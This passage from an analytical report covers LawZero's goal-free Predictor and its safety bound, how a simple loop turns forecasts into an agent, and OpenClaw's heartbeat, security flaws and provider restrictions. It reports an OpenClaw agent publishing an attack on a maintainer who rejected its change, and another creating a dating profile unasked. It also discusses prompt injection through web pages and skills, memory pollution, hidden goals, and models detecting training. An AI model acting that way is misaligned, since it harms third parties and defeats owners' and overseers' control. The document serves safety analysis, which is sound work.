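If Δ reaches a set threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure leads to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 10%, Δ would be about 1.35, meaning the answer nearly quadruples the odds of harm.

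The scaffold also has to handle self-fulfilling predictions. If it announces a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers may stay calm, and if it announces 90%, they may rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast may therefore turn out to be right, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. The design requires code to choose by a stated rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. This is a choice about what should happen in the world, and making it in readable code keeps it out of the Predictor.

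### What the safety bound assumes

Training might still produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the cases where this matters. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They prove that at every step of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

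*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. *C* is the greatest factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of those errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

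They say that the number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A network that had learned one false rule, such as that flattering a lonely person is harmless, could make thousands of these errors at once. They accept in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary without losing much accuracy.

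For *C*, they argue that training which ignores consequences does not favor dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would be accidental. This is plausible but not proved. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. A search that found many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

Even the ideal Bayesian answers need a further assumption, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to serious harm. The bound also doesn't cover hostile queries, misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or honest mistakes due to missing data or computation. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

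### A predictor and a short program

Turning the Predictor into an agent would be simple. The 2025 paper describes a user who repeatedly asks the Predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out the answer and includes the new observations in the next query. It is easier to see where the goal is in a variant that uses only forecasts.

Suppose a shop's website is down at nine in the morning. A program has a list of possible actions, such as restarting the server, undoing the latest update and reading the error log. It repeats three steps:

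1. For each action, it asks the Predictor how likely the website is to be working at noon if the program takes this action next and then continues by the same rule.
2. It takes the action with the highest probability.
3. It adds the result to the record, and stops if the website works.

The program chooses the action *a* that maximises Q(*G* | *h*, do(*a*)), where Q is the Predictor's estimate, *G* is the goal, *h* is the record so far and do(*a*) means the program takes action *a*.

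The predictor might estimate an 80% chance that the website recovers if the program reads the log, and 70% if it restarts the server. Reading the log scores higher because it makes the later steps more likely to work, even though it repairs nothing itself. The program reads the log and finds that the disk is full. In the next round, deleting the old backups gets 95%, and moving them to another disk, which takes longer, gets 90%. The program deletes the backups and the website recovers.

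The goal is in the question given to the Predictor, so changing "working" to "down" would make the Predictor guide sabotage without any change to its parameters. The backups were lost because the goal didn't mention them. The Predictor could have forecast the loss, but the program didn't query it about backups. A guardrail would add that query, but anyone with access to the code could delete it. Lu and Bengio describe a similar intended use, in which a scaffold proposes a software patch and the Predictor estimates whether it will fix the fault, interrupt a vital service or open a new weakness.

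The program also needs a list of actions, which could come from its author, another model, or perhaps the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to retain the information needed for ordinary next-word prediction, so the program could query it for the command an experienced administrator would probably type next.

This example supports the idea that a competent model can be made autonomous with very little extra work. The forecasts require all the difficult judgement, and the clerk from the first section could run the loop with a few lines of instructions. But the goal and the rule to keep going come from those instructions, so premise 3 of the argument for latent agency fails. Someone watching only the finished system gather information, recover from setbacks and pursue an aim for hours might wrongly conclude that the model wanted the website repaired. Autonomous behaviour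 in a scaffold is therefore weak evidence of goals in the model.

The conversion would work less well if the forecasts were noisy. Choosing the highest forecast favours overestimates, just as choosing scaffolds by benchmark score does. Similarly, a program that searches for actions the guardrail will accept favours those whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Good average accuracy is therefore not enough to make such an agent safe, and the safety bound doesn't cover such agents.

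### Services, tools and agents

The idea that powerful AI need not be an agent is older than LawZero. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could become very capable as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. One service might design a bridge, another might criticise the design, and people would decide whether to build it. No service would need a long-term goal of its own. Drexler did not deny that people could also build agents out of such services, as the website program builds one out of forecasts.

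Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs will become agents for two reasons. The first is economic. A system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that acts by itself, so competition pushes users to remove the person. The second is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computation, and one that chooses well will learn more than a system that receives a fixed dataset.

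The economic argument barely weakens the claim that the Predictor has no goals, since users can automate the scaffold without changing the Predictor. The argument about intelligence is a more serious objection, because it implies that the best predictor would itself be an agent. The large gain from training in METR's GPT-4 experiment is some support for this second argument, if part of that training was practice at taking actions.

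Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search, run code and consult databases for the Predictor. If a learned component chooses these tool calls, its training should reward it for making predictions more accurate, not for any effect on the world. In the 2025 paper, they similarly propose choosing experiments by how much each would reduce uncertainty between competing theories, and having people carry them out. This answers part of Gwern's point, but it introduces a component that selects actions to reach an objective, even if the objective is only accuracy. Bengio and colleagues accept that training the Predictor itself through interaction and feedback would bring back the pressures they want to avoid, and they don't show that a system without such training could compete.

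### Hidden goals and uncertain meanings

A network trained only to predict might still develop an internal process with an aim of its own, which could give accurate answers almost everywhere and false ones when it mattered. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to coordinate many errors, so the argument again depends on *C* and *R*. They add that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into statements that the Predictor scores, so a misleading explanation should conflict with other probabilities and raise the training error. They admit that this doesn't cover beliefs the network can't express in words.

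Another objection is that the Predictor's answer "this policy reduces crime" might mean only that people tend to say so, since outside mathematics and science nearly all the training data would be records of what people said. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the literal meaning, because a single fact can explain many separate statements, measurements and contradictions more compactly than a separate account of each. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing. Their argument seems most convincing where measurements exist. Where nearly everyone holds a mistaken belief, the belief explains their statements roughly as well as the truth would.

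### Tests so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It sets requirements for turning raw text into records of facts and communication acts, but gives no finished method. The tests it proposes for future work include comparing answers to factual questions with answers about what people say, and checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. Developers could fine-tune an existing language model with the new kind of data and objective, although the full design calls for training from scratch to avoid inheriting human drives.

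LawZero's research page lists one experimental paper. In it, researchers disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes use one of these disturbances during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognise that it is being trained. That possibility matters for any plan to judge a model by its behaviour in training, but the experiment doesn't test whether a Predictor without goals is possible, or how well one would forecast.

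## OpenClaw and other third-party agents on rented and open-weight models

LawZero's safety bound covers the Predictor but not an agent that someone else builds around it. Any developer whose model outsiders can use has the same problem. Manus and OpenClaw, two well-known agents built by people who had not trained a leading model, show how easily outsiders can build an agent around a model and how much control the model's developer keeps.

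### Manus and OpenClaw

The start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025. The first version ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company rented from Anthropic, and on fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Each task had its own virtual computer in the cloud, with a browser, a command line and a file system. A user could ask for a market report, close the page and come back later for the result. Early testers reported crashes, endless loops and factual mistakes.

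Manus co-founder Yichao Ji described its scaffold in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025). A typical task took about 50 tool calls, long enough for a model to lose track of its goal. Manus therefore had the model keep a to-do file and rewrite it as it worked, so that the goal always appeared near the end of the prompt. It also left failed actions in the record, because this made the model less likely to repeat them. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the record lead to more errors, which seems to conflict with this, but their models received no signal that a sum was wrong, whereas an agent's record usually shows an error message right after the failed action.

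OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025. It became known as Clawdbot and changed its name twice in late January 2026, after Anthropic complained that the name was too close to "Claude". It works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Gemini and DeepSeek, and users talk to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, each agent has its own workspace, files and memory, and keeps running when nobody is talking to it. Users can also give an agent access to their email, calendar and other accounts, and install "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks.

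AutoGPT needed a user to start it on each objective, but OpenClaw has a timer, which its documentation calls the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, the program prompts the model to read a checklist file, follow it strictly and reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. The checklist might include looking for urgent email or preparing for upcoming meetings.

Much of what looks like initiative in an OpenClaw agent therefore comes from the timer and the checklist. OpenClaw doesn't call the model if the checklist file is empty, but if the file is missing, it calls the model and lets it decide what to do. Running OpenClaw without the file could roughly test whether a model finds work for itself. However, the default prompt forbids the model to infer tasks from old conversations, so a model that did nothing might be following instructions.

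The heartbeat also explains some of the disputes over cost described below. According to the documentation, a heartbeat that includes the whole conversation can use about 100,000 tokens. Running one every half hour would then use 4.8 million tokens a day, which costs about $14 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's list price of $3 per million input tokens, even if nothing happens. Starting a fresh session each time reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per heartbeat, or less than a dollar a day. Users can also run the heartbeat on a small model on their own computer.

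OpenClaw spread quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that the project had 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by 2 March, and that an estimated 135,000 copies were running by early April. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project moved to an independent foundation.

### What went wrong

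Some OpenClaw agents did things their owners had not expected. A computer science student told an agent to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for AI agents, and later found that it had created a dating profile and was screening possible matches. Willison (2026) describes another case, in which an account that was probably running OpenClaw offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used piece of charting software. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published an attack on him.

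Both agents took several steps that nobody had listed for them, which requires some ability to plan. But the student's instruction was broad enough to cover a dating site for agents, and the attack alone doesn't show how much the owner's instructions encouraged it. Neither case is good evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

Security problems were more common. An OpenClaw agent reads web pages and messages from strangers, and the model may treat instructions hidden in them as the user's. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability.

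Together, the heartbeat and the memory give a model persistence, but they can also preserve its mistakes. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent came across false claims during its scheduled activity, stored them and relied on them in later conversations. Ordinary misinformation was enough to cause this, without an attacker planting hidden instructions. The experiments used a version of OpenClaw from before a fix.

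Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks in March 2026. In September, Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default. OpenAI, however, runs persistent agents internally. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes how the company isolates them from other systems, reviews their actions automatically and monitors them.

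### What a provider can do about a rented model

Most OpenClaw users rent a model, so their calls pass through the provider's computers. The provider can set terms, limit the number of calls, look for misuse and close accounts. Google and Anthropic used these powers against third-party agents in early 2026, mainly to save computing capacity.

In February Google cut off people who were using OpenClaw to reach Gemini through Antigravity, its coding product. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* quotes a Google engineer who blamed "malicious usage" for slowing the service but accepted that some users hadn't known they were breaking the terms. Several people said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google said it had blocked only Antigravity. Steinberger responded that OpenClaw would drop support for Google. Within days Google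 was restoring accounts, according to a company post that the blog DeepakNess quotes.

Anthropic's policy changed several times:

- Early in the year, before Google's move, it introduced "client fingerprinting", which VentureBeat reports effectively locked out third-party scaffolds such as OpenClaw. It also banned some users but later reversed this, according to DeepakNess.
- On 4 April it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw. They could still use Claude in OpenClaw, but had to pay for each use.
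- In May it announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for third-party agents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* puts the credit at $20 to $200, depending on the plan.
- On 15 June it paused that change. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits.

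Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in April that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". VentureBeat adds that Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse text the model has already processed, which makes each call cheaper. The Next Web reports that a busy OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude in a day under a $200 monthly plan. That must be rare, because the same article estimates that a task costs $0.50 to $2, so $1,000 would pay for at least 500 tasks.

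Some users reported that their costs rose to 10 to 50 times what they had been. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes the limits as a chance for OpenAI to attract heavy users. Anyone willing to pay full price could still run the same agent on the same model, and others could switch models by changing a setting. The restrictions made third-party agents more expensive but didn't prevent their use, and don't show how well a provider could block an agent it considered dangerous.

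Newer rules focus more on who gets access than on which scaffold they use. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required approval for services that connect other people directly to its models, such as gateways that pass requests to several companies' models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that an app does not need approval merely because it builds a model into its own features. A gateway can hide which customer sent a request, which makes it harder to close the right account.

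A provider could also try to make its model less useful in other people's scaffolds. Refusing to support tool calls would not achieve much, because any scaffold can have the model write commands in marked blocks of text instead. METR did this with DeepSeek-R1, which also lacked support for tool calls.

Withholding the model's hidden reasoning might work better. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when the scaffold preserved that reasoning between calls and condensed long conversations. A provider that offered these features only in its own products could put rival agents at a serious disadvantage, at least on tasks like these. But the restriction would make the model less attractive to paying developers, and Astra could recover some of the lost performance by writing better notes.

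### Open weights remove these controls

None of these limits apply to a model that people run on their own machines. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (Roumeliotis and Sapkota, 2026) describes a setup in which OpenClaw is the agent and Ollama, a free program, runs the model locally. The model's developer can't see the prompts, count the calls or close an account. It can attach a licence but has no technical means of enforcing it.

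Roumeliotis and Sapkota found that performance on their test tasks rose with each layer they added, and concluded that tool use and lasting memory come from the whole system rather than the model alone. That is true almost by definition, since a model without storage can't remember anything from one session to the next. It doesn't follow that planning or error recovery also comes from the software.

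Users of open-weight models give up some ability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the larger figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

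That lag may matter little to criminals. They could pair automated tools with a cheap open model and try known methods on many targets. This takes more persistence than ingenuity, and a simple loop can keep the model trying.

### How much a scaffold alone could restore

Suppose a developer trained a model to reason, left out agent training to make it safer, and released it. The cases in earlier sections give a rough estimate of how much agentic ability outsiders could recover with a scaffold.

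DeepSeek-R1 is the closest real example. In METR's June 2025 measurements, R1 had a 50% time horizon of 27 minutes in a general-purpose scaffold. Two leading models released within about three months of R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had horizons of 54 and 92 minutes. R1's horizon was therefore half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and about 30% of o3's.

A different calculation, based on METR's GPT-4 experiment, gives a similar fraction. The pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks in the basic scaffold, and METR's best scaffold raised the trained model's score by 8 points. METR didn't test the pretrained model in that scaffold, but the same gain would have brought it to 13%, about a third of the trained agent's 38%.

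These fractions can be converted into time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, R1's shortfall is worth

7 × log₂(54/27) = 7 months against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and

7 × log₂(92/27) ≈ 12 months against o3.

Among more recent models, the horizon has doubled roughly every four months, which would reduce the delay to between four and seven months. Withholding agent training might therefore set outsiders back by four months to a year, which is similar to estimates of how far open-weight models trail.

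The estimate could be much too high or much too low. R1 differed from the other two models in more than agent training, and a weaker base model may explain some of its shortfall. METR might also have got better results from R1 with more work on the scaffold. Scaffolds that compensate for a model's specific weaknesses can help a lot on short tasks. For example, little-coder more than doubled a small model's score on programming exercises. But nobody has shown a comparable gain on work that takes hours.

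With open weights, users can also add the missing training. NVIDIA's shorter course of agent fine-tuning uses 33 billion tokens. Applying it to a model with 30 billion active parameters takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. A modern processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 4,100 hours and cost around $10,000 at $2.50 an hour. Collecting good records of agents at work would probably cost much more than this, unless someone had already published them. Most hobbyists couldn't afford the total, but a company or a government easily could.

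Withholding agent training is also hard to test because most leading open-weight models, such as Zhipu AI's GLM models, already include it, in GLM's case at several stages. If one developer left it out, users would probably download a rival's model instead of adding the training themselves. Withholding it could make a real difference only if every developer with a comparable model did the same, or if that developer were far ahead of the others.

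### Scaffolds spread as well

A company's best scaffold can leak even if the company tries to keep it secret while letting others use its model. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in a routine software release, and copies spread online within hours.

The leak probably did little to make other people's agents more capable. METR had found in February that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench with Claude Code, but people could already use Claude Code, and several good coding scaffolds were free. The code also doesn't show how Anthropic trained its models to work in it.

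Even without a leak, developers had begun to run scaffolds with models from other companies. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers who save money by running Claude Code with alternatives, including OpenAI's models. Projects also borrow features from each other. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a feature of its Hermes agent that wakes an idle session at set intervals, and credits the idea to another project, Prime-Agent.

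If no suitable scaffold exists, a model may be able to write one. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by asking coding agents to build other agents. Each coding agent had 12 or 24 hours, a set of practice tasks and a service that scored its attempts. The agent it built then ran on hidden tasks, using a fixed, weaker model, either Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks covered competition mathematics, science questions, programming contests, software repair and command-line work.

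Each of the 39 combinations of coding model and task had three runs. Only five had a higher average than the human-built baseline:

| Task | Coding model | Average score of the agents it built | Human-built baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.7% | 55.5% |
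| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 32.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Opus 4.6's two wins are much smaller than the variation between its own runs, so only the first and fourth rows are at all convincing. But the baseline for software repair and command-line work was the better of two established scaffolds. If it had been the other one, OpenHands, four combinations would have won on those tasks instead of two, bringing the total to seven.

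The averages also understate what a user could get by running the process several times and keeping the best scaffold. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 10 points. Opus 4.6, for instance, built software-repair agents that scored 60%, 51% and 22%. In nine of the 39 combinations, the best of the three runs beat the baseline's average, though choosing that run by its test score inflates this count somewhat.

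Lu and colleagues found that the best agents for software and command-line work were simple loops with a few tools and one reminder to check the work before finishing. The weaker coding agents often settled on a poor design early and spent their remaining time fixing small faults. Some built agents that saved no partial answers, so they scored zero when they ran out of time. Writing an unusually good scaffold was still difficult for these models. But a person who wants to turn a strong model into an agent doesn't need to beat the best human design, and can download a good loop for free.

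### Testing for agents that nobody has built yet

Safety testers have to judge a model before its users have finished improving it, which is why they need a safety margin.

The right width for the margin depends on how the developer releases the model. If people can only rent the model and can't fine-tune it, the margin has to cover better prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts. Scaffolds added 8 points in METR's GPT-4 experiment, although scaffolds tuned to a single benchmark have added far more. If people can download the weights, the margin also has to cover further training, which added 26 points in the same experiment.

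The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes both ideas. This voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities in tests, such as scaffolds, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning. They must put in at least as much effort as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test it the way they expect people to use it, for instance with an equivalent scaffold. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for abilities the tests missed and for improvements made after the tests.

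By this standard, a developer can't call a model safe just because it behaves like a chatbot in a chat window. A test of R1 would have to include something like METR's scaffold and some agent training, since anyone can fine-tune R1. But the code lets the developer choose the size of the margin, and forecasts of later gains are very uncertain.

A wrong guess about the safety margin is easier to correct for a rented model than for an open-weight one. If a new scaffold makes a rented model dangerous, the provider can limit access to the model, add monitoring or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose the margin once, before release, and it has to be wide enough for every scaffold and training method that people will invent while copies remain in use.
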